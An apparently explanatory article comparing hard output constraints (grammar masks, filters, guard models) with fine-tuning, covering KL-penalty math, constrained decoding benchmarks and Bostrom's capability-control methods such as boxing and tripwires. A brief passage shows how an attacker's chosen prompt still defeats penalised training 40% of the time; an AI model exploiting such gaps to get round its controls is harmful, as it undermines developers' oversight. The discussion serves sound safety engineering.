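# Controlling AI outputs: architectural constraints compared with behavioural fine-tuning

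## How a language model produces output and where it can be controlled

Developers control an AI system's output, meaning the text, code or action it produces, in two broad ways. An architectural constraint is a fixed mechanism, built into the model or around it, that rules out some outputs or limits what information can reach them. Its designers set it, and training does not alter it. Behavioural fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples, preferences or rewards until it tends to behave as its developers want. Suppose a bank does not want its chatbot to repeat customers' card numbers. It could add a program that deletes every sixteen-digit number from the replies, which is an architectural constraint, or fine-tune the chatbot on thousands of conversations in which it declines to repeat card numbers. A careful bank would do both, but the two methods fail in different ways because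 of how a language model turns numbers into words.

### Tokens, weights and training

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. From the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, called the next-token distribution. Ordinary software outside the network then picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from this formula. Small chances accumulate over a long response, so a token with a 2 in 100,000 chance at every step will appear in about 2% of responses that are a thousand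 tokens long.

Softmax raises the number *e* to the power of each token's score, then divides by the total. Because *e* to any finite power is positive, the network itself never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, rounding aside. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before drawing one, but this doesn't reliably exclude a forbidden word, which can be quite probable.

The scores depend on the weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a large text collection, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the error (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models with about 7 billion and 32 billion weights, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Predicting text well does not make a model helpful, truthful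 or safe, because much of the text is none of these things.

Fine-tuning further adjusts the same weights using far less data. Developers now usually apply several kinds in sequence, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists the three main ones as supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, much as in pretraining. Training on preferences needs only a judgement about which of two responses is better. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on people's rankings. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to raise the scores. Direct preference optimization uses neither a reward model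 nor new responses, and adjusts the weights directly on the ranked pairs. Where a program can check an answer, it can replace the human judge. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with a mathematics reward of 1 if the answer matched a reference and 0 otherwise, and a code reward based on running test cases. For open-ended chat, which a program cannot check this way, they had another language model give a score between 0 and 1.

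Fine-tuning can change behaviour a great deal with relatively little computation. Türkoğlu gives the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by fine-tuning GPT-3. Human labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of a GPT-3 with 175 billion. For the largest models, fine-tuning took about 65 units of computation, less than 2% of the 3,640 used for pretraining. Yet on tasks where the answer had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT still added information that was not in the text in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced less toxic text than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Current models do much better, but the mathematics of fine-tuning also leads us to expect that it will make unwanted outputs much rarer without eliminating them.

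### What a penalty leaves behind

Left to itself, reinforcement learning pushes a model toward whatever response scores highest. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the best solution under reward alone puts all the probability on the top-scoring response, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With an imperfect reward there is a further danger, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for the usual correction: training can exploit the reward model's errors. The correction is a charge for moving away from the old model. Training then aims to maximise

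average reward under the new model − *b* × KL(new, old)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, take log(new(*y*)/old(*y*)) for each possible response *y* and average over the responses that the new model gives. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the number *b* sets the price of each unit of it. For any given prompt, exactly one distribution maximises the objective:

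new(*y*) = old(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*

Here *r*(*y*) is the reward and *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves this in a few lines. If T(*y*) is the right-hand side, or target, then *r*(*y*) = *b* log(T(*y*)/old(*y*)) + *b* log *Z*, and substituting this into the objective gives *b* log *Z* − *b* × KL(new, T). The first term does not depend on the new model. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the new model equals the target.

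If the reward is 0 for responses that keep a rule and −*p* for responses that break it, the formula multiplies the old probability of each rule-breaking response by exp(−*p*/*b*) and then rescales all the probabilities. The factor is positive for any finite penalty, so every output that was possible before remains possible. If the penalty is infinite, the factor is zero, which removes the rule-breaking responses and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. The new distribution is then the old one conditioned on the allowed outputs. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave normally.

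Suppose a model breaks a rule in 2% of its outputs, the penalty is 0.5, and *b* is 0.1, the value that *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports for the largest model of an earlier Olmo family. The factor is then exp(−5), or about 1/148. The rule-breaking share shrinks from 0.02 to 0.000135 while the rest stays at 0.98. After rescaling, the model produces about 137 violations per million outputs, compared with none under a working hard constraint, which makes the forbidden outputs impossible.

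| Penalty (*b* = 0.1) | Violations if the old rate was 2% | Violations if the old rate was 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 per million | 99% |
| 0.25 | about 1,670 per million | 89% |
| 0.5 | about 137 per million | 40% |
| 1 | about 1 per million | 0.4% |
| infinite | 0 | 0 |

The right-hand column matters more than the middle one when someone is trying to make the model misbehave. The solution applies to each prompt separately, and a penalty of 0.5 divides the odds of a violation by 148, whatever they were before. An attacker who finds a prompt on which the old model broke the rule 99% of the time will therefore still succeed in 40% of attempts.

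A very high penalty suppresses harmless responses that the violation detector flags by mistake as thoroughly as it suppresses real violations. In the ideal solution, developers could set the penalty that high without harming permitted outputs, provided the detector made no such mistakes.

Software can also reach the infinite-penalty solution without any training. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) defines a hard constraint as a yes-or-no check that every output with a probability above zero must pass. If software draws responses from the old model, discards any that fail the check and returns the first that passes, the results follow the conditioned distribution exactly. This takes an average of 1.02 draws per answer in the 2% case and 100 on the hostile prompt. For rules that the old model hardly ever satisfies, it takes too many draws to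 be practical. Removing forbidden tokens from the distribution at each step takes less computation and is just as strict, but it gives the permitted responses different relative probabilities than conditioning would.

Training alone cannot, in general, produce the conditioned distribution. Kim and colleagues prove that if P ≠ NP (the standard conjecture that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check), then for some models and easily checked rules, no efficiently computable token-by-token model has the conditioned distribution. The proof uses a model that writes a puzzle followed by an attempted solution, and a rule that admits only correct solutions. An efficient model that matched the conditioned distribution would give a puzzle a positive probability only if the puzzle had a solution, so its probabilities could be used to determine quickly which puzzles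 can be solved. The result concerns an exact match to the conditioned distribution. Even a useless model that always answers with one harmless sentence can follow the rule without matching that distribution.

Real training only approximates even the finite-penalty solution, because the model learns from sampled responses, and these contain fewer violations as its violation rate falls. At 137 violations per million responses, sampling one response to each of the 104,869 prompts in the reinforcement-learning set for Olmo 3's reasoning model would produce about 14 violations. Ettinger and colleagues sample several responses to each prompt and drop any group whose rewards are all equal, because equal rewards give no direction for updating the model. If the reward measured only compliance with the rule, the model would learn nothing from a prompt on which no sampled response broke the rule.

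Other gaps come from the KL term. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) shows that shrinking *b* toward zero has the same limit as an infinite penalty, which is the old distribution with the wrong answers filtered out. But training does not follow the formula there. As *b* falls, the reward dominates the updates, and the model concentrates on a few good answers while neglecting others that the target would keep. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that some ways of using KL estimates bias the weight updates and can destabilise training or even make it collapse.

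Many recent recipes leave the term out. Ettinger and colleagues removed it, describing this as common practice, and found that training stayed stable. With *b* at zero, the formula no longer defines a distribution, and the size and number of updates limit how far the model moves. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) had already observed that explicit KL penalties often change little compared with stopping the training early. A real model's figure might therefore be much higher or lower than 137 per million, but softmax alone ensures that it is not zero. As Kim and colleagues note, fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every response that the old model could produce remains possible in the new one.

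### Four places for a constraint

An architectural constraint can act on the choice of tokens. Before the software draws each token, it can apply a mask, which is a rule that sets some tokens' probabilities to zero. Recomputing the mask at every step can make a whole response follow a given grammar. The developer needs access to the probabilities to do this, and customers of a closed model often lack it.

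A constraint can be built into the model's wiring to limit which information each part of the calculation can use. Models of this family already have one such constraint, a causal mask, which stops the calculation at each position from using any later token, whatever the values of the weights.

The software around the model is a third place where output can be controlled. Programs can screen prompts before the model receives them, inspect responses before the user sees them, or refuse to carry out an action that the model requests. The draw-and-discard procedure and the bank's deletion of card numbers are both controls of this kind. None of these controls requires knowledge of the network's internal workings.

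Finally, developers can limit what the weights contain, mainly by leaving material out of the training data. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) notes that a model whose training data never mention a word is extremely unlikely to produce it. The model could still produce the word, and a user can always type it into the prompt. The paper also describes a study in which filtering the data made harmful text less likely but lowered the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

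Surveys more often classify controls by stage of development. Ji and colleagues start with pretraining data, then cover supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (with human feedback or with written principles), and filters on prompts and outputs. Farris's (2025) chapter on constraints in *How Large Language Models Work* uses a similar scheme, which the publisher, Manning, summarises as four methods of control: changing the training data, changing the base training process, fine-tuning, and processing the output with code. This order is sensible for someone building a system, but it is less useful for working out what a control guarantees, because it puts a fixed list of banned words in the same class as a trained toxicity detector.

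Not every architectural feature guarantees a behaviour. Some are inductive biases, which make a behaviour easier to learn without ensuring it. The causal mask is a hard constraint, but the position codes that accompany it, numerical signals marking where each token stands in the text, are an inductive bias because they make word order available to the network while training determines how the network uses it. Describing safety as "built into the architecture" can obscure this distinction. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) mentions one design that encodes the priority of different instructions in the model's input layer. The network receives a label for each piece of text, but the label does not force the network to follow it.

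Many constraints also contain trained parts. In Xu and colleagues' system, a separate guard model assesses each request before the main model receives it. If the guard model rates the request as high risk, the software returns a standard refusal. Otherwise, the software adds a written risk report before the request and passes both to the main model. Because this routing is fixed, a request rated as high risk never reaches the main model, but whether a harmful request gets that rating depends on the guard model's training.

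Fine-tuning can even leave fewer violations than a filter. An output filter that catches 99% of violations would let through 200 per million from the model that breaks its rule 2% of the time, compared with the 137 that remained after the ideal penalised training. Using both would leave between one and two per million if the filter missed violations at random. That assumption is optimistic, because the violations that survive training may well be the hardest to recognise.

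Ji and colleagues concluded in 2023 that even the most advanced controls cannot guarantee that a model will never produce an undesirable output. They are right, because no program can check whether an output is undesirable. But a guarantee is possible for narrower rules that a program can check. The bank's deletion program, for example, lets no sixteen-digit number through, although the model could still leak a card number by spelling out the digits in words, which the program was not designed to catch.

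### Capability control and motivation selection

The division between the two approaches predates the systems discussed here. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted ways of controlling a machine far more capable than people into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises the main forms of capability control. Boxing restricts the system's contact with the outside world. Stunting limits its abilities or information, and tripwires shut it down if it crosses a set boundary in a test. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves its goals. Bostrom's forms of motivation selection include writing goals or rules directly into the system, and starting with a creature whose motives are already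 good and making it more intelligent.

Filters resemble boxing, and leaving material out of the training data resembles stunting. Fine-tuning is closest to motivation selection, though one can describe it entirely as a change in probabilities without assuming that the model wants anything. The fit is also loose because Bostrom classed incentives as capability control, although they work through rewards. An incentive changes what serves the system's goals without changing the goals themselves, whereas reinforcement learning changes the weights. Bostrom thought the question was which set of methods suited the situation. The reading-group post raises the worry that capability control is only a stopgap until someone less careful builds an unconstrained system.

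The technical research developed separately at first. Korbak and colleagues trace the KL penalty to 2017 work by Natasha Jaques and others, under the name conservative fine-tuning. They credit a 2019 paper by Daniel Ziegler and others with the method that adds human preferences. InstructGPT and ChatGPT made that method famous in 2022. Training with rewards that a program can check has since become a standard additional stage. The old division survives, in plainer terms, in Xu and colleagues' distinction between methods that change the model's weights and methods that leave the weights alone and intervene when a request arrives.

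### Comparing the methods

Controls such as grammar masks and preference training differ in how widely they apply, how exactly someone must specify the wanted behaviour, and what they assume about the inside of the model and the ways it can fail. A mask on sixteen-digit numbers covers one rule, whereas preference training can reach any behaviour that a judge can rank. A hard constraint needs a rule that a program can apply, a reward needs a score, and examples need only people who can recognise a good answer, which is why developers use training for qualities such as tact. The bank's deletion program assumes nothing about the network, but it relies on card numbers appearing in an expected format. Leaving material out of the training data assumes that neither the prompt nor the model's other knowledge will supply it. Fine-tuning assumes that a tendency learned on the training prompts will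 carry over to different prompts, including those an attacker has chosen because the tendency fails on them.

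## Output formats: grammar masks compared with training

When another program reads a language model's output, the output must follow an exact format. If a model copies figures from invoices into an accounting system, one missing bracket can make a whole record unreadable. Most developers use JSON, a notation that pairs named fields with values, as in {"value": 42}. A JSON schema specifies the fields and types that the JSON must have. Developers can train a model to follow schemas, or they can mask every token that would break the schema. A program can check the result either way, so output formats are a good place to start comparing the two methods.

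### From a schema to a mask

Developers call this kind of masking constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) illustrates it with a schema for an object that has a single required field, "value", containing a number. Software first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that can build every valid output and nothing else. Leaving out spaces, signs and decimal points, two rules are enough here:

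object → {"value": number }

number → digit, or digit followed by number

A program called a parser then checks the output against these rules as it grows. At the start, tokens such as { and {" are allowed, while "Sure" is not. Once the output reads {"val, a second opening brace would break the rules, so the software must recompute the allowed tokens after every step. The token that ends the response is allowed only when the object is complete.

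The mask sets the probability of every other token to zero, and the software rescales what is left:

masked(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / *Z* for an allowed token *v*, and 0 otherwise

*Z* is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens. Suppose the output so far is `{"value":` and the model gives 0.5 to the token `4`, 0.2 to the token `7`, and 0.3 to a quotation mark, which would begin text instead of a number. The mask removes the quotation mark, *Z* is 0.7, and the probabilities of the two digits become 0.71 and 0.29.

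Structures that can nest to any depth need a more powerful grammar than a finite-state machine can check. A finite-state machine, the simplest checking program, has a fixed number of states and no other memory. To check that brackets match, it must use those states to track how many are open. If a machine has 50 states, at least two of the counts from one to 51 must leave it in the same state. It will then accept the wrong number of closing brackets for one count or reject the right number for the other. A context-free grammar can describe unlimited nesting because its rules can refer to themselves, and its parser tracks open brackets with a stack, adding an entry for each opening bracket and removing one for each closing bracket. OpenAI gives the example of a web page whose elements each contain a list of further elements, to any depth. If a schema limits the depth, a finite-state machine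 is enough, although it needs more states as the limit rises.

Tracking the output's position in the grammar is harder because tokens rarely match the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a grammar with operators named bvand, bvlshr and bvor. After the tokens b and v, the parser has not moved, because no operator is complete. A second component, the lexer, tracks progress within a word and records that only these three operators remain possible. Testing the whole vocabulary against the grammar at each step would be slow, so tools do much of the work in advance. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that a finite-state machine can recognise which parser stacks accept a given token. Its method uses this result to look up precomputed masks, and generates text almost as fast as an unconstrained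 model.

A grammar mask can speed up generation. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token for an unconstrained model on function-call schemas, compared with 30.3 with the tool Outlines and 6.4 with the tool Guidance. Guidance was faster because it doesn't run the model for every token.

The procedure assumes that a model writes from left to right, but diffusion language models fill in several positions at once. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, illustrate the problem with the valid numbers "1." and ".1". A full stop is allowed in either position, but choosing the positions independently can produce the invalid "..". Their method calculates over the whole sequence instead. On a function-calling benchmark, it raised Dream-7B's accuracy from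 63.9% to 71.5% when the model took its most probable tokens. The method covers only rules that a finite-state machine can express, which excludes nesting to unlimited depth.

### What the guarantee covers

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) presented masking as an alternative to training. OpenAI's customers could not use it at the time because the company's service did not reveal token probabilities. In August 2024, OpenAI added the method to its service. On the company's benchmark, a GPT-4 model from 2023 had scored below 40%. A new version of GPT-4o, trained to understand complicated schemas, scored 93%, and adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%.

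The difference between 93% and 100% reliability matters to anyone building software on top of a model. At 93%, if failures were independent, a task that needed ten correctly formatted outputs would finish without a format error only 48% of the time.

OpenAI listed several exceptions. An output can be incomplete if it reaches the length limit. The company also left the model a way to refuse unsafe requests, which a mask allowing nothing but the schema would have closed off. And the values can be wrong, since a schema that asks for a number accepts any number. (Narrow fields have another use, limiting what text from an untrusted source can pass on to the rest of a system.)

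OpenAI supported only a subset of the schema language, which ruled out many real schemas. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six tools in early 2025. OpenAI's tool accepted 89% of the function-call schemas but only 9% of a harder group from the code-sharing site GitHub, whose schemas had 100 to 500 fields each. Its outputs were valid for every schema it accepted in both groups. XGrammar, an open-source tool, accepted 69% of the harder group but produced valid output for only 28%. Without any mask, the small model used to test the open-source tools produced valid output for 13%.

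A tool can be too strict, excluding outputs that the schema allows, or too loose, allowing outputs that the schema forbids. Geng and colleagues checked for both with the official JSON Schema test suite, which covers 45 feature categories. XGrammar was too loose on at least one test in 38 categories, and Guidance in one category. A hard constraint therefore guarantees only that outputs match the grammar the tool has built, which may differ from the schema.

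Masks take little effort to make when a precise description of the format already exists. In *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) automatically translated the published specifications of web services into masks for code that calls those services. The masks eliminated illegal addresses, request methods and arguments, and more than doubled average correctness on the paper's synthetic tasks. The researchers did not try fine-tuning, partly because they saw no source of enough good training data and partly because the specifications keep changing, which can make a trained model out of date. Software can generate a new mask from each new specification.

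### Training a model to follow schemas

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) relied on training alone in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. One missing comma invalidates a whole JSON output, so a model learns little from a reward of 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else. Their checking program instead based the reward on the proportion of the output that was correct. They also trained the model to write short comments about the structure while generating the output, and the checker ignored these comments.

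On their benchmark, Llama-3.1 8B's score rose from 36.45% to 60.59% with supervised fine-tuning and to 79.67% with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 61.06%. About one output in five still failed after reinforcement learning. A working mask would have prevented most of the purely structural errors, but some tasks have requirements that an ordinary schema mask doesn't enforce. In one, a field's description specifies in plain English that certain words must appear in an encoded form, and a grammar built only from the field's type would accept any text there. On tasks with such custom formats, reinforcement learning raised the score from 33.07% to 78.67%. However, training lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems answered in JSON from 95.91% to 90.90%.

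*STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026) directly compares training and grammar masks on the task of reading a report and filling in a given schema with the right values. To make the examples, a language model wrote a report around each table in a set of spreadsheets and proposed a schema and a filled-in JSON object. A program then discarded any example containing a value it could not find in the table. This left 18,560 training examples and 851 test examples with reliable answers.

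Training Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights, raised the share of outputs that matched the answer exactly from 38.03% to 74.27%. The share of individual values that were correct rose from 68.83% to 90.69%, and schema validity from 91.15% to 98.24%. The grammar tool, XGrammar, could not compile 53 of the 851 schemas because they used features it did not support. On the other 798, adding the grammar to the model before training raised validity by 3.1 percentage points but lowered exact matches by 4.1.

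| Qwen3-4B | Schemas tested | Valid | Exact match | Values correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no grammar | 798 | 92.1% | 38.4% | 69.1% |
| Untrained, grammar | 798 | 95.2% | 34.3% | 66.9% |
| Trained, no grammar | 851 | 98.2% | 74.3% | 90.7% |
| Trained, grammar | 851 | 94.1% | 74.5% | 88.5% |

The hard constraint left 4.8% of outputs invalid, which is odd. Only 0.2% of outputs could not be parsed as JSON, so running out of space explains few of the failures. The rest parsed but broke the schema, which a mask that fully enforced the schema would have prevented. XGrammar must have enforced something looser, as Geng and colleagues had found it often did. The comparison therefore measures training against one particular tool, and a grammar that followed the schema more closely would have produced more valid outputs than training did.

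Adding the grammar to the trained model did not help either. Validity fell by four points, correct values fell by two, and exact matches hardly changed. Ahn and colleagues explain in Appendix D that the grammar could only remove tokens that the trained model would have produced correctly. The trained model already followed the schema in 98.2% of cases, so even a perfect mask could have improved this by less than two points, and a tool that was too strict in places could do more harm than good. Part of the drop may also come from the 53 schemas that XGrammar could not compile, which are included in the last row of the table. Ahn and colleagues do not say how they handled them.

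The results of training depended heavily on the data. Ahn and colleagues trained the same model in the same way on three other datasets, and all three made it worse than no training. Validity fell by 6.8 points with examples built from the JSONSchemaBench schemas, 16.2 with data extracted from web pages, and 47.9 with function calls. A mask avoids this risk because it doesn't learn from examples.

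The benefits of training also carried over unevenly to real documents. On political-advertising invoices of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the untrained model's validity dropped to 84.8%, while the trained model's stayed at 100%. On 194 business and government documents, training raised validity from 78.0% to 84.9% but lowered the accuracy of the values from 39.1% to 34.5%. Ahn and colleagues suggest that the model learned to end its lists early because their training reports were too short and contained too few repetitive records. The training data also had no examples in which the right entry was an empty field.

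Training was more efficient than the grammar at run time. The grammar added about 9% to the untrained model's median response time and cut the number of requests handled per second by 15%, and each schema took 19 milliseconds to compile. The trained model ran slightly faster than the untrained one because its outputs were shorter, but someone had to build the dataset and train the model first.

### Whether format constraints harm reasoning

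The drop in exact matches is part of a longer dispute. In 2024, *Let Me Speak Freely?* by Zhi Rui Tam and others reported that models reason less accurately when they must write in JSON. Will Kurt of the company dottxt replied that poor prompts and badly designed schemas had caused the decline. In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues proved in *Constrained Decoding* that under certain conditions a mask cannot lower expected accuracy.

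The proof is short. Take a prompt and a piece of reasoning that the model has already written, and hold both fixed. Let *Y* be the right final answer, made up of *T* tokens. Without a mask, the probability of *Y* is the product of its tokens' probabilities. With a mask, the software divides each of those probabilities by *Z*, the total probability of the tokens allowed at that step, so

*P*masked(*Y*) = *P*(*Y*) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*ᴛ) ≥ *P*(*Y*)

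Every *Z* is above zero and at most 1, so dividing by them either raises the probability of the right answer or leaves it unchanged. If the model would give the right answer 60% of the time and the *Z* values multiply to 0.8, the mask raises that to 75%. The probability rises whenever the mask removes a token that had some probability along the path to the right answer. The mask also does no harm under greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the most probable token. If greedy decoding already produces the right answer, all of that answer's tokens survive the mask and remain the most probable.

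The proof applies only when the two cases being compared share the same prompt, expected format and reasoning, and the constraint allows the right answer in a form that the scoring accepts. When the constraint also covers the reasoning, the proof does not establish a general result, because the mask may remove good lines of reasoning along with bad ones. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped, but Qwen3.5-4B's score fell by 6.6 points on a set of competition mathematics problems.

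Their experiments used eleven open models, ten of which solved the tasks while the eleventh only extracted final answers from the others' reasoning. One task was to join the last letters of four names. In one version the model put both its reasoning and its answer inside JSON. In another it reasoned freely and then wrote only the answer in JSON. These are some of the accuracies:

| Last-letter task | All in JSON, no mask | All in JSON, mask | Free reasoning first, no mask | Free reasoning first, mask |
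|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0% | 2.0% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0% | 43.8% | 42.5% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 79.6% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1% | 88.9% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

With the prompt and format held fixed, the mask helped in every pair. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely without a mask and 2.0% when it wrote everything in JSON under a mask. The JSON prompt caused the drop, since the model scored zero with that prompt and no mask, but a comparison of only the first two scores would blame the mask. The comparisons that Nguyen and colleagues criticise likewise fail to hold the prompt and format fixed. A grammar that leaves no room for reasoning also makes the comparison unequal, because the reasoning is then no longer the same.

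Llama3-8B's 17.4-point gain with free reasoning came entirely from an added rule that the answer must have exactly four letters. A mask that enforced only the JSON format changed nothing. In one output, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", and the rule forced the missing letter. The improvement is real, but it relies on knowledge of the task that the schema's writer supplied. Strict scoring probably accounts for much of the gain in the JSON columns, because it rejected correct JSON wrapped in code-formatting marks. A developer could remove those marks with a line or two of code.

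Geng and colleagues had already found small gains on three reasoning tasks from the earlier dispute, using Kurt's revised prompts. With Guidance, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 54.0% on last letters, from 52.6% to 55.9% on tracking shuffled objects, and from 80.1% to 83.8% on school mathematics.

Other losses arise when the mask excludes an answer that the scoring would accept. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately caused such a loss by asking models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" and then masking both words, leaving only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 points, even though the substitutes counted as correct.

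An example from Geng and colleagues shows how the same thing can happen by accident. The right answer is 89000, but the model tends to write "89,000", and a mask that bans the comma leads it to write "890000". Suppose that after "89" the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the comma, 0.2 to "000" and 0.1 to "0000". With the mask, the model answers correctly 67% of the time. That is up from 20% if the scoring rejects commas, but down from 90% if it ignores them. Only the second case breaks the proof's condition.

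The loss in *STAGE* probably has this cause too. The proof implies that, apart from sampling noise, exact matches could not have fallen if the mask had allowed every output that counted as one. They fell by 4.1 points, so XGrammar seems to have excluded some outputs that the scoring would have accepted. The scoring ignored spacing and field order, and a grammar that fixed either one would have this effect. Ahn and colleagues instead argue that a constraint cannot supply a value the model lacks. This explains why the grammar did not increase exact matches, but not why they fell.

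In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested eleven models on several benchmarks, and a similar mismatch could explain their findings. Models with only pretraining often did better under constraints, while models fine-tuned to follow instructions frequently did worse on tasks that required them to write text. The constraints pushed the fine-tuned models from ordinary language into structured wording to which they gave lower probability. Good results required adapted prompts and enough worked examples, which fits the view that the prompt and the grammar have to specify the same output.

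### How masking distorts probabilities

The proof compares a mask with a single unmasked attempt and counts any invalid output as wrong. Discarding invalid outputs and sampling again gives the model's own distribution conditioned on validity, and a mask can perform badly compared with that baseline.

Suppose a model starts its output with token A (probability 0.9) or token B (probability 0.1). The probability that it then produces a valid ending is 0.01 after A, perhaps because A naturally begins a reply that does not fit the schema, and 0.9 after B. Both tokens can lead to valid output, so the mask allows both and leaves their probabilities unchanged. The masked model therefore starts with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces it into one of the rare valid endings. In the unmasked model, valid outputs starting with A have a probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and those starting with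 B have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so 91% of valid outputs start with B.

| | One unmasked attempt | Mask | Exact conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, starts with A | 0.9% | 90% | 9% |
| Valid, starts with B | 9% | 10% | 91% |
| Invalid | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

If the right answers all start with B, this agrees with the proof by Nguyen and colleagues, because the mask raises the chance of such an output from 9% to 10%. Discarding failures and trying again would raise it to 91%, but would take about ten attempts on average.

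Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* that masked outputs can be grammatical but improbable under the model, and therefore poor. Özgü and colleagues adapt one of their examples. A grammar accepts 00000 and every five-digit string of zeros and ones that starts with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce 00000 once in 17 times. With a mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because it starts with 0 half the time and the mask then allows only zeros. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the finding to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by guessing several tokens and then checking them.

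*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the exact correction. Let *h* be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from a given piece of text, will end with a valid output. The right probability for the next token *v* is then

exact(*v*) = *p*(*v*) × *h*(text so far plus *v*) / *h*(text so far)

For token B this is 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.099, or 91%. An ordinary mask treats *h* as if it were the same for every allowed token. Computing *h* means adding up the probabilities of all possible valid endings, which is impractical for a real model and grammar.

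### Correcting the distortion

The remedies estimate *h* or avoid the need for it. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, records every invalid output it encounters and removes that output's probability from later attempts. With enough attempts, it reaches the exact distribution. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp can be slow because it has to encounter each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with output length. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp's intermediate results can also be badly skewed. The paper instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that repeatedly propose changes to a sample and accept or reject them so that the results gradually approach the desired distribution.

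SHIM, a 2026 method by Özgü and colleagues, learns an estimate of *h* in advance. For each grammar, it draws 1,000 outputs from the unconstrained model and records which are valid. It uses these to train a very small model to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this prediction and rescales. Forbidden tokens stay at zero whatever the small model predicts, so its errors can distort the probabilities but cannot let an invalid token through.

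Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on 14 grammars for expressions about binary numbers. Its two full versions came four to five times closer to the exact distribution than ordinary masking did, measured by average Kullback–Leibler divergence. The simpler version took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for ordinary masking and 16.62 for ASAp. ASAp, limited to 100 samples per grammar, did worse than ordinary masking on 11 of the 14 grammars. The Monte Carlo method took 2.4 to 20 times as long as SHIM per valid output. Results on database queries were less clear, partly because there were only four, and ordinary masking was best on one.

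Training the main model also reduces the distortion, and the proof by Nguyen and colleagues leads to a limit on how large it can be. Neither masking nor exact conditioning ever lowers the probability of a valid output. If the unmasked model produces invalid output with probability *e*, each method redistributes only that much probability among the valid outputs, so the two can differ by at most *e* on the probability of any event. In the example with A and B, *e* was 0.901, which allowed the large error. For a model that breaks the format in 1.8% of its outputs, as the trained model in *STAGE* did, a faithful mask would differ from exact conditioning by at most 1.8 percentage points on average. OpenAI's combination of training first and masking second also makes sense because training leaves less probability for the mask to redistribute.

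*GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask on during training. It rewards each complete output that the model generates under the grammar, and includes a KL penalty. In the example with A and B, if the forced endings after A earn low rewards, the model can learn to start with B. It cannot learn this from the mask alone, which checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how good that ending would be.

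## Illegal moves in games and robotics: masks and shields compared with penalties

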